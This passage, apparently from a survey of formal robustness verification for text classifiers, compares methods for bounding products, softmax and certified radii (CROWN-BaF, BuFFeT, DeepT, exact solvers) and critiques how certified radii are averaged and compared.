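Any weighted average of two valid upper planes is also a valid upper plane. All these mixtures have the same average gap over the rectangle, so the average gap gives no reason to prefer one, although their highest values range from 7 to 10. Huang and colleagues argue that the proof depends on the gap at the input where the margin is lowest, which nobody knows in advance. Their verifier therefore gives each bound an adjustable weight and uses gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the final margin.

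Huang and colleagues also tried a second family of planes, built from quadratic surfaces that bound the product. These surfaces reduce the average gap to two thirds of the best plane's, but the verifier can only pass on linear bounds, so it has to replace each surface with a tangent plane. The tangent plane at the centre of the rectangle is the half-and-half mixture from the table. Tangent planes at other points never have a smaller average gap, and in the example the best tangent plane gives 7.125 instead of 7. In practice, mixing also gave a larger average radius than the tangent planes in all 18 combinations of model and norm.

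Liu and colleagues reach the same mixtures by another route in their verifier BuFFeT. Call the two upper planes U₁ and U₂. The lower of the two is always a valid bound, and one can write it as

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

This bound is tighter than either plane but no longer linear, and keeping both planes for every product would make the number of bounds grow exponentially. BuFFeT therefore replaces the ReLU with a line below it, α times the ReLU's input, where α is between 0 and 1. This gives (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, which is CROWN-BaF's plane when α is 0 and the mirror plane when α is 1. This form helps because choosing a plane for a product becomes choosing a line below a ReLU, for which verification researchers already have many techniques.

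Liu and colleagues use two of these techniques. Their o-BuFFeT tunes α by gradient descent, much as Huang and colleagues do. Their r-BuFFeT uses a rule that sets α to 0 or 1 according to whether U₁ − U₂ can go further below zero or further above it. With only the plain ranges of x and y, both distances equal (b − a)(d − c), so the rule always gives a tie. It needs bounds on U₁ − U₂ in terms of the embeddings, which can extend further on one side of zero once earlier layers have added their own slack. In the example, U₁ − U₂ is 4t, so even these bounds give a tie between a plane that reaches 10 and one that reaches 8, and the rule excludes the mixture that gives 7.

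Better planes should help more in deeper networks, because looseness compounds from layer to layer. Huang and colleagues tested this in a three-layer model by measuring the width of the ranges after each of its six sets of dot products, at a fixed ℓ2 distance of 0.3. Their ranges were narrower than CROWN-BaF's, and the advantage grew with depth.

### Bounding softmax

Softmax gives position i a weight of e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(sⱼ) over all positions, where s stands for the attention scores. CROWN-BaF bounds each exponential, adds the bounds, bounds the reciprocal of the sum, and then bounds the product of that reciprocal and the numerator.

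Softmax is hard to bound tightly because e^(sᵢ) appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For example, if there are two positions, with s₁ between 0 and 1 and s₂ between −1 and 0, the first position's weight lies between 0.5 and 0.881. Interval arithmetic bounds the numerator (1 to 2.718) and the denominator (1.368 to 3.718) separately, so the computed range for the quotient is 0.269 to 1.987, even though a softmax weight can never exceed 1. CROWN-BaF is more precise because its linear bounds keep part of the connection between numerator and denominator, but the looseness from each stage still widens the ranges for the next.

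GaLileo bounds the whole softmax function in one step. A position's weight rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises, so its lowest and highest values occur at known corners of the box of possible scores. For the lower bound, GaLileo starts a plane at the corner where the weight is lowest and chooses one slope for each score. It holds the other scores at that corner and takes the smaller of the slope at the corner and the average slope along the edge. Because it treats each score separately, it needs about 2n cases for n words, whereas directly extending older methods would need up to 3ⁿ.

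However, the formula as printed in the paper is unsound, because changing several scores together can raise a softmax weight by less than the sum of their separate effects. In the two-position example, the weight is lowest at s₁ = s₂ = 0, where it is 0.5. Either raising s₁ to 1 or lowering s₂ to −1 increases it to 0.731, so the formula gives each score a slope of magnitude 0.231. At the opposite corner, where s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.962, but the true weight is 0.881.

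Using the smallest slope anywhere in the box would repair the formula, but the plane would then be looser, reaching only 0.71 at that corner. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) notes that GaLileo's original code is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains the same error. Until someone settles whether it does, GaLileo's radii, including the 0.012 for Yelp quoted earlier, are not established lower bounds on the exact radius. It is also unclear how much of GaLileo's advantage over CROWN-BaF would remain after the repair.

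*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses curved bounds whose tangent planes are always sound. We can build such a bound for the two-position example by writing the first weight as 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)). The difference s₂ − s₁ lies between −2 and 0, where the exponential never exceeds the line 1 + 0.432(s₂ − s₁). Replacing the exponential with this line makes the denominator larger and the fraction smaller, so the result is a lower bound on the weight. This bound is also convex, so a tangent plane never rises above it. The tangent at the middle of the range gives 0.462 at the lowest corner and 0.814 at the highest, below the true values of 0.5 and 0.881.

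Rezazadeh and Davoodi go further for the case where the verifier has only the range of each score. They point out that it needs only the lowest possible value of one weighted sum, c₁ × weight₁ + c₂ × weight₂ and so on, where the coefficients c come from the rest of the network, rather than separate bounds on all the softmax weights. They prove that this minimum occurs with every score at one end of its range. The positions with the smallest coefficients take their highest scores and the rest take their lowest, so the verifier only has to sort the coefficients and find the cut-off between the two groups.

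For example, suppose the coefficients are 1, 2 and 6, and each exponential lies between 1 and 2. Only four of the eight corners are candidates.

| Positions at their highest score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| none | (1 + 2 + 6)/3 = 3 |
| the first | (2 + 2 + 6)/4 = 2.5 |
| the first two | (2 + 4 + 6)/5 = 2.4 |
| all three | (2 + 4 + 12)/6 = 3 |

The exact minimum is 2.4, which is the best bound any sound method can prove from only the coefficients and the separate score ranges. A tighter bound requires information that those ranges leave out, such as whether two scores rise together or whether a score and a value depend on the same word. Linear bounds can keep some of this information when the verifier carries them back to the embeddings, so they can give a better final margin than the exact minimum does.

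Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested the method on image classifiers, not text classifiers. In one setting with small handwritten-digit classifiers, it raised the share of certified inputs from 20.3% to 77.8%, so the softmax step alone can determine whether a proof succeeds.

### Forward and backward passes

Verifiers also differ in how they carry bounds through the network. In a forward pass, the verifier expresses each neuron's bounds in terms of the embeddings as soon as it reaches that neuron, and builds the next layer's bounds from them. In a backward pass, it starts from the neuron being bounded and substitutes in the bounds of earlier layers, one layer at a time, until it reaches the embeddings.

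The backward pass is usually tighter because terms can cancel before the verifier replaces them with bounds. Suppose z = ReLU(t) with t between −1 and 1, and the next layer computes p = 2z and q = z. Then p − 2q is always zero. A backward pass substitutes first and gets exactly 2z − 2z = 0. A forward pass has already replaced z with the linear bounds z ≥ t and z ≤ (t + 1)/2. These give p ≥ 2t and q ≤ (t + 1)/2, so it can only prove that p − 2q ≥ t − 1, which may be as low as −2. Shi and colleagues show that slack in the forward pass grows with the absolute values of the weights, while in the backward pass positive and negative weights can offset each other.

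A full backward pass is computationally demanding in a Transformer because every position depends on every other, and the verifier has to store coefficients for all pairs of positions. CROWN-BaF ("backward and forward") uses a forward pass inside self-attention and a backward pass elsewhere. When the backward pass reaches an attention layer, it uses the forward pass's bounds, which are expressed in terms of the perturbed embeddings, and skips everything before that layer. For a sentence of n words, this reduces the number of coefficient matrices by a factor of about n.

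Shi and colleagues measured the effect on models a quarter as wide as their main ones, because the full backward pass needed too many computing resources at full width. They reported the average ℓ2 radii for one perturbed word and the times in seconds.

| Method | Yelp radius | Yelp time | SST radius | SST time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 | 0.366 | 12.6 |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 | 0.439 | 178.8 |
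| Both (CROWN-BaF) | 0.946 | 26.0 | 0.439 | 24.3 |

The combination is five to seven times as fast as the full backward pass and gives almost the same radius. The forward pass alone takes about half as long as the combination but loses 37% of the radius on Yelp and 17% on SST. Results for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ follow the same pattern. The comparison does not show whether the combination stays this close to the full backward pass on wider models.

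### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a third way to represent the values neurons can take, between an interval and a pair of linear bounds. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as a sequence of affine forms with common generators. Each form expresses a neuron's value as a fixed centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols e₁, e₂ and so on, each ranging from −1 to 1. Because neurons share these symbols, the zonotope captures how their values vary together. If p = 5 + e₁ and q = 3 + e₁, then p − q is exactly 2.

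As *PaRoT* (2020) explains, linear layers introduce no new error into a zonotope, although they require more computation than with boxes. Nonlinear steps do introduce error, which the verifier represents with new noise symbols. For example, the earlier product of x = 2 + e and y = 3 − e is 6 + e − e². The term −e² lies between −1 and 0, so the zonotope replaces it with −0.5 + 0.5e′, where e′ is a new symbol. The result, 5.5 + e + 0.5e′, has a maximum of 7, which matches the bound from the best mixture of planes without any tuning.

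The zonotope does worse when the factors are independent. With x = 2 + e₁ and y = 3 + e₂, the product is 6 + 3e₁ + 2e₂ + e₁e₂, and replacing the last term with a new symbol allows values down to 0. CROWN-BaF's lower plane gives the true minimum, 2. A zonotope has to enclose a nonlinear function between two parallel planes, whereas linear relaxation can use planes with different slopes.

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduces DeepT, a zonotope verifier for Transformers designed for ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations as well as ℓ∞. The noise symbols in an ordinary zonotope vary independently, so together they describe a box. An ℓ∞ ball is already a box, but an ℓ2 ball would have to be replaced by the box that encloses it, the same loss that reduced the radius from 0.4 to 0.286 in the linear example. DeepT's multi-norm zonotope adds symbols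 that are jointly bounded in ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, so it can represent the original ball exactly.

With hundreds of thousands of products per layer, new symbols would soon use up memory, so DeepT reduces their number as it runs. A common method is to merge several small terms in each neuron into one new term that no other neuron shares. This is sound but loses some information about how the neurons depend on each other. If neurons p and q both equal e₁ + 0.1e₂, their difference is zero. After the verifier replaces e₂ with a separate symbol in each neuron, the computed difference can be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Keeping more symbols takes more memory but may let a zonotope verifier prove a larger radius.

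Zhang and colleagues describe DeepT as more precise but slower than CROWN-BaF, while Huang and colleagues describe it as faster but no more precise.

### Which improvements combine

A verifier can combine better bounds on products with better bounds on softmax, because the two apply to different operations. Huang and colleagues call the two lines of work orthogonal and suggest using their planes with the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues. BuFFeT's planes would work equally well with those bounds. But combining BuFFeT with Huang and colleagues' mixtures would add nothing, since both methods search the same family of planes and differ only in how they choose the weights.

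DROWN's refinement should also combine with most of the others, because it narrows the ranges that enter a nonlinear step, and every product plane or softmax bound described here becomes tighter when its input ranges shrink. The running times would multiply, however. Two passes with tuned planes would take about twice as long as one, and tuning already makes a verifier many times slower than CROWN-BaF.

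Moving a bound from linear relaxation to zonotopes is harder because zonotopes require the lower and upper bounding planes to be parallel. When Zhang and colleagues used their softmax bound in a zonotope verifier, the average radius was larger than DeepT's in seven of nine settings and smaller in the other two.

Verifiers can also be combined. Rezazadeh and Davoodi compute one lower bound on the margin with ordinary linear relaxation and another with their exact softmax minimum, then keep the higher one. The result is at least as tight as either bound alone, and it is sound as long as both bounds are.

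## How far the certified radius lies below the true one

Comparing two sound verifiers on the same instance shows which one proves the larger radius, but both radii may be far below the exact one. Estimating the gap requires an upper bound on the exact radius, which the attack radius provides. Dividing the certified radius by the attack radius gives a lower bound on the share of the exact radius that the verifier has proved.

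### Trying every word in the vocabulary

Shi and colleagues found their attack radii by trying every word in the vocabulary at each position in turn. They used 10 correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 words from each dataset. The table gives the average certified radius of CROWN-BaF as a percentage of the average attack radius.

| Dataset | Layers | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
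| Yelp | 1 | 13% | 48% | 27% |
| Yelp | 2 | 3% | 14% | 8% |
| Yelp | 3 | 2% | 7% | 3% |
| SST | 1 | 30% | 69% | 32% |
| SST | 2 | 24% | 50% | 23% |
| SST | 3 | 13% | 29% | 13% |

On the one-layer SST model with ℓ2 distance, the average radius CROWN-BaF certifies is at least 69% of the average exact radius, so no sound verifier could improve on it by more than about 45%. On the three-layer Yelp model, this lower bound is only 7%, so the average could be improved up to fifteenfold, though an improvement that large may not be possible.

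This search is practical only for one word at a time. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, searching a 32-word sentence takes 320,000 runs of the classifier. Changing two words at once would take about 50 billion runs, because there are 496 pairs of positions and 100 million pairs of replacement words for each. Shi and colleagues therefore report no attack radii for two-word perturbations.

They consider the gap reasonable, since earlier work on feed-forward networks found upper bounds about 10 times as large as the certified radii. But an attack on an image can end at almost any point in the input space, whereas their search can end only at points that correspond to words. The search's upper bounds are probably further above the exact radius than an image attack's, so the same ratio would suggest that the verifier is tighter for text.

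Some certificates are quick to compute but loose. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs errors in BERT-type classifiers and certifies a radius around each repaired input. The radius is the margin divided by 2L, where L is the product of the largest factors by which the last two weight matrices can each stretch a vector. This formula assumes that both matrices stretch the perturbation by their largest factor, so the certified radius can be far below the exact one. The perturbation applies at an inner layer, so these radii are not comparable with those for word embeddings.

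### Why the verifier may be tighter than the ratio suggests

For single-word swaps, the attack radius found by brute-force search is exact, so no closer word in the vocabulary flips the label. But the certificate covers a continuous ball, and points between the words may flip the label at a smaller distance, so the attack radius is only an upper bound on the exact radius for the ball.

In the earlier linear example, with margin 2 + 3d₁ + 4d₂, the exact ℓ2 radius is 0.4, and the crude verifier that used a square certified 0.286. Suppose the vocabulary offers only three replacements.

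| Change in the embedding | ℓ2 distance | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0.1) | 0.51 | 0.9 | unchanged |
| (−0.9, 0) | 0.90 | −0.7 | flipped |
| (0.3, −0.9) | 0.95 | −0.7 | flipped |

The certified radius is 32% of the attack radius of 0.9, but 71% of the exact radius of 0.4. Even a perfect verifier would reach only 44% of the attack radius, because the classifier's prediction changes at a point 0.4 from the input that does not correspond to any word.

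The choice of norm affects this gap too. The embeddings in Shi and colleagues' main models have 256 coordinates, so the ℓ1 length of a change ranges from 1 times its ℓ2 length, if only one coordinate changes, to 16 times, if all coordinates change equally. Their average ℓ1 attack radii are 13.3 to 14.0 times the ℓ2 ones, so the words that flip the prediction differ from the originals in most coordinates. An adversary with an ℓ1 budget would do best to change only the most sensitive coordinate, as in the linear example, but no word is likely to lie at the resulting point. The ℓ1 attack radii are therefore probably the loosest upper bounds, which may explain much of the difference between 13% and 48% on the one-layer Yelp model. A gradient-based attack that could stop anywhere in the ball would help separate the two effects.

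### Does a smaller certified radius mean a less robust model?

Certified radii shrink as models get deeper, and it is tempting to conclude that deeper models are less robust. That argument has three premises:

1. The certified radius falls with depth.
2. When the certified radius falls, the exact radius falls too.
3. A model with a smaller exact radius is less robust to the changes that matter.

The measurements support the claim that certified radii fall as layers are added. On Yelp, the average ℓ2 radius drops by 85%, from 0.483 with one layer to 0.072 with three. The average radius drops in every norm tested on both Yelp and SST, though the measurements cover only 10 sentences per dataset.

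Inferring exact radii from certified ones is the weak step, because it requires the verifier to prove roughly the same share of the exact radius at every depth. On Yelp, however, the average attack radius rises from 1.005 to 1.090 while the certified radius falls, so the exact radius could lie anywhere in a wider range.

These bounds are consistent with exact averages of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one, two and three layers, but also with 0.9 for all three models or a rise from 0.5 to 1.0. The data would establish that the three-layer model has a smaller average radius than the one-layer model only if the three-layer model's attack radius were below 0.483, the certified radius of the one-layer model, but it is more than twice that.

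Results from a tighter verifier are direct evidence that the certified share of the true radius changes with depth. Liu and colleagues ran CROWN-BaF and o-BuFFeT on the same instances with ℓ1 distance. With one layer, the two performed similarly on SST and o-BuFFeT was slightly better on Yelp. With six layers, o-BuFFeT certified radii up to 3.6 times as large. An instance's exact radius doesn't depend on the verifier, so in the most extreme case CROWN-BaF had certified at most 28% of it. At least part of the fall in certified radius with depth therefore comes from the verifier, as one would expect if slack in the bounds compounds from layer to layer. The similar results with one layer don't prove that both verifiers are tight there, because they share most of their other relaxations.

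Whether the exact radius is the right measure of robustness depends on which changes matter. If only single-word swaps matter, the brute-force search has already measured the distance to the nearest harmful one. Going from one layer to three changes this distance little, raising it by about 8% on Yelp and lowering it by about 10% on SST. If every point in the ball matters, the exact radius is the right measure, but the bounds on it are too far apart to rank the Yelp models.

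So the argument fails on Yelp, although its conclusion could still be true. A comparison of two models is sound only if the certified radius of one exceeds the attack radius of the other, or if a method computes both radii exactly.

### Searching for closer flips with a tree

La Malfa and colleagues bound the exact radius (their "maximal safe radius") from above with a tree search and from below with linear bounds. They use two older kinds of network: convolutional networks, which process short windows of text, and LSTMs, which read a text word by word. The lower bounds come from existing linear-relaxation tools, CNN-Cert for the convolutional networks and POPQORN for the LSTMs.

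The tree search can change several words without trying every combination. Each branch at the first level stands for one position in the text. The program samples replacements there from the 1,000 or 10,000 nearest words and records the largest drop in the classifier's confidence. It then extends the most promising branch by adding a second position, and so on. To choose a branch, it computes

Q/N + 0.5√(2 ln N′/N),

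where Q is the branch's score based on the drop in confidence, N is the number of visits to it, and N′ is the number of visits to its parent. The first term favours branches that have already hurt the classifier, while the second favours branches that the search has rarely tried. A grammatical filter removes replacements that don't suit the sentence, such as a noun where only a verb would fit. Any remaining text that flips the label gives an upper bound.

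The table shows results for changes to a single word, measured in ℓ2 distance, with 50-dimensional embeddings. "Polarity" is the embedding that mainly records whether a word is positive or negative, and GloVe is a general-purpose embedding based on which words occur together. IMDB contains film reviews and NEWS contains news items.

| Dataset and embedding | Average certified radius, all words | Average distance to a flip, where found | Words with a flip found |
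|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, polarity | 0.394 | 0.41 | 1.4% |
| IMDB, GloVe | 0.133 | 0.39 | 5.1% |
| SST, polarity | 0.029 | 0.444 | 19.9% |
| SST, GloVe | 0.053 | 0.385 | 37.4% |
| NEWS, GloVe | 0.013 | 0.405 | 34.0% |

Dividing the average certified radius by the average distance to a flip would be misleading because the two averages cover different words. In the first row the result would be 96%, but the search found flips for only 1.4% of the words. These are probably the most sensitive words, with certified radii well below the average.

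La Malfa and colleagues also report an average upper bound over all words. When the search finds no flip for a word, they use the diameter of the embedding space as its upper bound, which is 7.07 in 50 dimensions. For the polarity embedding on IMDB, the reported average is 0.986 of the diameter. The search found flips for 1.4% of words, at an average of 0.058 of the diameter, and 1.4% × 0.058 + 98.6% × 1 gives almost the same figure. The reported upper bound therefore mostly reflects how often the search failed. When it fails, a flip may still exist among words that the program never sampled or that the filter removed.

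For a few words in IMDB reviews, with embeddings of 5 or 10 dimensions, the certified radius exceeds the diameter of the embedding space. No replacement for such a word can flip the label, so the lower bound is sufficient and no search for an adversarial replacement is needed.

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that robustness declines as embeddings get larger. This argument has the same weakness as the one about depth. On SST with the polarity embedding, the average certified radius falls from 0.623 in 5 dimensions to 0.023 in 100. They say that the tree search confirms the trend. But on NEWS, the only dataset with single-word search results in both 50 and 100 dimensions, the share of words with a flip falls from 34.0% in 50 dimensions to 29.1% in 100 with GloVe, and from 30.6% to 27.7% with a version trained on Twitter posts. These results don't cover smaller embeddings, where most of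 the fall in the certified radius occurs, so the cause of that fall is still unknown.

The experiments capped texts at 14 to 100 words, depending on the dataset, and included no Transformers. Even so, the lower-bound computation was too demanding for some of the 100-dimensional embeddings.

### Bounds that tighten as the program runs

The bounds above can stay far apart no matter how long the programs run, because the linear relaxations are loose by a fixed amount. *TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) avoids this by counting changed words instead of measuring embedding distance. If each word has a limited list of synonyms, the perturbation set is finite and a program can test every member.

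TextVerifier first runs the classifier on every text that differs from the original in one word. If any of them flips the label, the nearest flip is one word away and the search ends. Otherwise, the program has proved that no one-word change flips the label, and it looks for an upper bound on the distance to the nearest flip before trying two-word changes.

To find the upper bound, the program ranks the replacements it has tested by how much each one lowers the classifier's confidence. It applies them one after another until the label flips, then restores as many original words as it can without reversing the flip. The number of words still changed is the upper bound. A user can stop the program at any time and keep the current bounds.

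For one Yelp review and a convolutional network, the bounds after the first round were 1 and 9. They met at 3 in the third round, when the program found three word changes that flipped the label. In a test with BERT, the classifier labeled about 900 of 1,000 sentences correctly, and the bounds met within two rounds for more than 850 of them. The verifier found these radii quickly, but they were small, since one or two synonyms were enough to flip nearly all of these sentences.

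TextVerifier's upper bounds are also closer to the true radius than those from standard attacks. For BERT on Yelp, its average after the first round was 4.12 changed words, while the best of six attacks needed 6.10. Because the program needs only the classifier's outputs, it can handle BERT's 110 million parameters, far more than the linear-relaxation verifiers handled in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

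Its limit is the number of combinations. Suppose a sentence has 20 replaceable words with 20 synonyms each.

| Words changed | Texts to test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 400 |
| 2 | 76,000 |
| 3 | 9,120,000 |

Sun and Ruan capped sentences at 50 words and synonyms at 20 per word on three datasets, and at 100 words and 50 synonyms on the fourth. The method works best on fragile classifiers, where it finds a text that changes the predicted label in the first rounds. Proving that a robust classifier withstands five changes would take far longer. The result is exact only for the texts the program checks, which exclude changes to words it rates as unimportant and any synonyms beyond the cap.

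### Computing the radius exactly

A continuous ball contains infinitely many points to check, so an exact method has to analyse the network itself. Liao and colleagues do this with a single optimisation that finds the closest input the network misclassifies. The solver, Gurobi, treats the perturbed input and all intermediate values as unknowns, with constraints that force them to follow the network's operations exactly.

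Each ReLU needs a yes-or-no variable that records whether it is on. Sparsemax, which replaces softmax here, also needs such variables to sort the attention scores and decide which positions receive any weight. The products inside attention stay in the problem as quadratic constraints, so the solver doesn't have to approximate them with planes.

Two additions speed up the search. First, the program computes a range for each sparsemax output, which rules out many settings of the yes-or-no variables. Second, it searches the ball in layers, for example up to distance 0.01, then from 0.01 to 0.02. If time runs out, the distance already searched without a flip is still a valid certified radius. On five test inputs, the additions together cut the average time from 2,367 to 223 seconds.

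The networks were tiny, with about 1,600 neurons, and predicted whether a car was about to leave its lane. Each input had 10 time steps of 14 numbers each, and only the last step could change. Even so, the problem for a one-layer Transformer had about 2,500 yes-or-no variables.

A rough calculation shows that the same encoding would need far more variables for text. For each position and attention head, it uses n² variables to sort n scores and another n to choose the positions with nonzero weight. With 10 positions and 2 heads, this comes to 2,200, which is most of the 2,500. A 32-word sentence and 4 heads, as in Shi and colleagues' models, would need about 135,000 for a single layer, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. An encoding designed for one changed word could leave out many of these variables in the first layer, where most scores stay fixed, but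 not in later layers.

The method also gives the exact radius of a sparsemax model, which may differ from that of a softmax model with similar accuracy. Rezazadeh and Davoodi note that exact methods in general do not scale to dense softmax attention.

Computing the true radius, where it works, allows the comparison between models that certified radii did not allow on Yelp. Liao and colleagues compared a Transformer with a feed-forward network of similar size on 60 inputs. The Transformer was more accurate, but its radius was smaller on 32 inputs, larger on 26 and the same on 2. For some inputs the solver needed more than an hour and gave only a lower bound on the Transformer's radius, but each of these bounds was already above the feed-forward network's radius. In a second test, they trained five networks of each kind and checked 20 inputs per network for robustness up to 0.01. The feed-forward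 networks passed on all 100 inputs and the Transformers on 69.

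## Combining radii over word positions and sentences

Each search returns a radius for one instance, but a results table usually gives a single figure for a whole model and dataset. For example, Shi and colleagues report an average ℓ2 radius of 0.483 for CROWN-BaF on their one-layer Yelp model, which they calculated in four steps.

1. Draw 10 random test sentences that the model classifies correctly and that have at most 32 words.
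2. Search for a certified radius at each word position separately, which gives 32 radii for a 32-word sentence.
3. Average the radii within each sentence.
4. Average the 10 results.

The figure can therefore combine the results of as many as 320 searches. When two words may change, step 2 covers every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues lowered the length limit to 16 words for this case, which still allows 120 pairs per sentence. They also report a version that takes the minimum instead of the average in step 3, which gives 0.384 for the same model.

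### The weakest position

An attacker who can change one word can usually also choose which word. Let r₁, …, rₙ be the certified radii at the n positions of a sentence, and suppose the attacker may move any one embedding by up to ε. A guarantee for the sentence has to hold at every position, so it covers only values of ε up to the smallest radius.

Suppose the radii for the words in "the food was terrible" are 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, but no certificate covers an attack that moves "terrible" by 0.4, although the prediction might survive it. The average doesn't give a guarantee for a randomly chosen position either. If nine positions have a radius of 0.1 and one has a radius of 1.1, the average is 0.2, but nine of the ten radii are smaller than that.

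Shi and colleagues used certified radii, divided by the length of each word's embedding, to find the words that matter most to a prediction. In 10 Yelp reviews, the smallest values belonged mostly to sentiment words such as "terrible" and "best", and the largest mostly to full stops. An average over positions therefore combines the radii of words that decide the label with those of punctuation that hardly affects it.

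These are CROWN-BaF's ℓ2 radii under both rules.

| Dataset | Layers | Average over positions | Minimum over positions | Minimum as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.483 | 0.384 | 80% |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 78% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.072 | 0.042 | 58% |
| SST | 1 | 0.454 | 0.418 | 92% |
| SST | 2 | 0.315 | 0.305 | 97% |
| SST | 3 | 0.173 | 0.169 | 98% |

On SST, it makes little difference whether the radii are averaged over word positions or the minimum is taken. On the three-layer Yelp model, the average is 1.7 times the minimum, which is the radius certified against an attacker who can choose the position.

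The figures in the minimum column are averages over 10 sentences, so some sentences presumably have smaller minima. To describe a whole test set, one can instead count the sentences whose weakest position has a certificate at a given ε. Counting instances gives a much higher success rate. If every sentence has 20 words and exactly one position fails at some ε, the verifier certifies 95% of the instances but does not certify any sentence at every position.

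Huang and colleagues average over only three positions per Yelp review. Their averages correspond to neither column of the table, and an attacker could choose a position they did not test.

### One set of radii, several winners

Papers also differ in how they combine instances. Suppose verifiers A and B produce these radii on the same model.

| Instance | A | B | A divided by B | B divided by A |
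|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.50 | 0.22 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 1.56 |

Verifier A has the higher mean radius, but B has the higher median and the larger radius on three of the four instances. The mean ratio depends on which verifier is in the numerator, since A's radius is on average 1.50 times B's, and B's is on average 1.56 times A's.

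This oddity is a general property of ratios. For any positive numbers, the mean multiplied by the mean of the reciprocals is at least 1, and equals 1 only if all the numbers are the same. So when the ratios vary, at least one of the two mean ratios exceeds 1, and often both do. The geometric mean (here the fourth root of the product of the four ratios) avoids the problem. It is 0.87 for A over B and the reciprocal, 1.15, for B over A, so B is ahead either way.

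Liu and colleagues average ratios to CROWN-BaF in a small experiment on the lower bound of the margin at a fixed radius. For each task, they divide the improvement by the absolute value of CROWN-BaF's margin. The averages are close enough to 1 (1.005 to 1.016) that swapping numerator and denominator would probably change little. But tasks on which CROWN-BaF's margin is near zero carry far more weight. Raising a margin from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as a 100% gain, while the same increase from 1.00 counts as 1%.

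Running both verifiers and keeping the larger radius each time would give a mean of 0.375, higher than either alone.

Win counts and means also disagree in real results. On Huang and colleagues' one-layer SST model with ℓ1 distance, CROWN-BaF won 22 instances and their verifier that mixes planes won 21, but the mixing verifier's mean radius was 0.34% higher, at 2.8683 against 2.8586. If the search used eight bisections, as in the earlier example, radii of this size come in steps of 0.01, so the difference is about one step per instance. With ℓ2 distance on the same model, CROWN-BaF and the tangent-plane verifier won seven instances each, although CROWN-BaF's mean was 8% higher.

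A win count also depends on which other verifiers are in the comparison. Huang and colleagues count no winner in a tie, so adding an exact copy of the leading verifier would reduce its wins to zero. Their table has a mistake, because it lists 54 wins in only 50 instances for the mixing verifier on a two-layer SST model.

### What plots keep and lose

A scatter plot avoids most of these problems. Liu and colleagues draw one point per task, with CROWN-BaF's radius on the horizontal axis and their own verifier's radius on the vertical axis. A point above the diagonal means their verifier certified a larger radius, and its distance from the diagonal shows how much larger. They rescale CROWN-BaF's radii to run from 0 to 1, so readers cannot see the original values. The diagonal still marks equal radii only if both axes use the same scaling factor.

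Huang and colleagues plot the difference in radius between each of their verifiers and CROWN-BaF for every instance, with the differences sorted by size. The plot makes losses easy to spot, but a gain of 0.01 looks the same whether the CROWN-BaF radius was 0.02 or 2.

Liu and colleagues also use box plots, which show the median, quartiles and extremes for each verifier but not which radii belong to the same instance. Suppose one verifier proves radii of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four instances, and another proves 2, 3, 4 and 1 on the same instances. Their box plots and means are identical, but the second verifier proves a larger radius on three of the four.

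### The mean as an area

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, defines certified accuracy at radius r as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. This share falls in steps as r increases. The area under its curve equals the mean certified radius if misclassified inputs count as zero.

To prove this, take N test inputs and let rᵢ be the certified radius of input i, or 0 if the model misclassifies it. Let C(r) be the certified accuracy at radius r.

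1. For any r above 0, input i counts towards C(r) exactly when r ≤ rᵢ.
2. Input i therefore adds 1/N to the height of the curve between 0 and rᵢ, and nothing beyond rᵢ. This adds rᵢ/N to the area.
3. Adding up all N inputs gives

∫₀^∞ C(r) dr = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)/N.

This is a case of the layer-cake representation. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) proves the same identity for the share of a model's features that an analysis recovers.

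In the example, A's curve is at 100% up to a radius of 0.1 and at 25% from there to 0.9, so its area is 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.3. B's curve is at 100% up to 0.2 and then falls to zero, so its area is 0.2. B certifies more instances at radii between 0.1 and 0.2, and A certifies more above 0.2. A has the higher mean only because of its large radius on one instance.

If only radii up to some limit R matter, one can stop the integral at R. This gives the mean with every radius above R replaced by R. With a limit of 0.3, A's mean falls to 0.15 and B's stays at 0.2. A's mean is higher than B's only if the limit is above 0.5.

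The identity also means that choosing a setting by area is the same as choosing it by mean radius. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) describes selecting one noise level per method to maximise the area under the certified-accuracy curve. The selected level has the highest mean radius, but another level may certify more inputs at the radius a user needs.

### When a higher mean is misleading

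The strongest criticism of the mean comes from work on randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier that takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the radius rises very steeply as the vote approaches unanimity. At a noise level of 1, increasing the share of correct votes on an input from 99% to 99.9% raises its radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Increasing the share from 0% to 76% on a different input adds the same amount to the mean. Training methods can therefore raise the mean by improving results on inputs that are already easy. Sun and colleagues found that leading methods did this on image data while getting worse on hard inputs.

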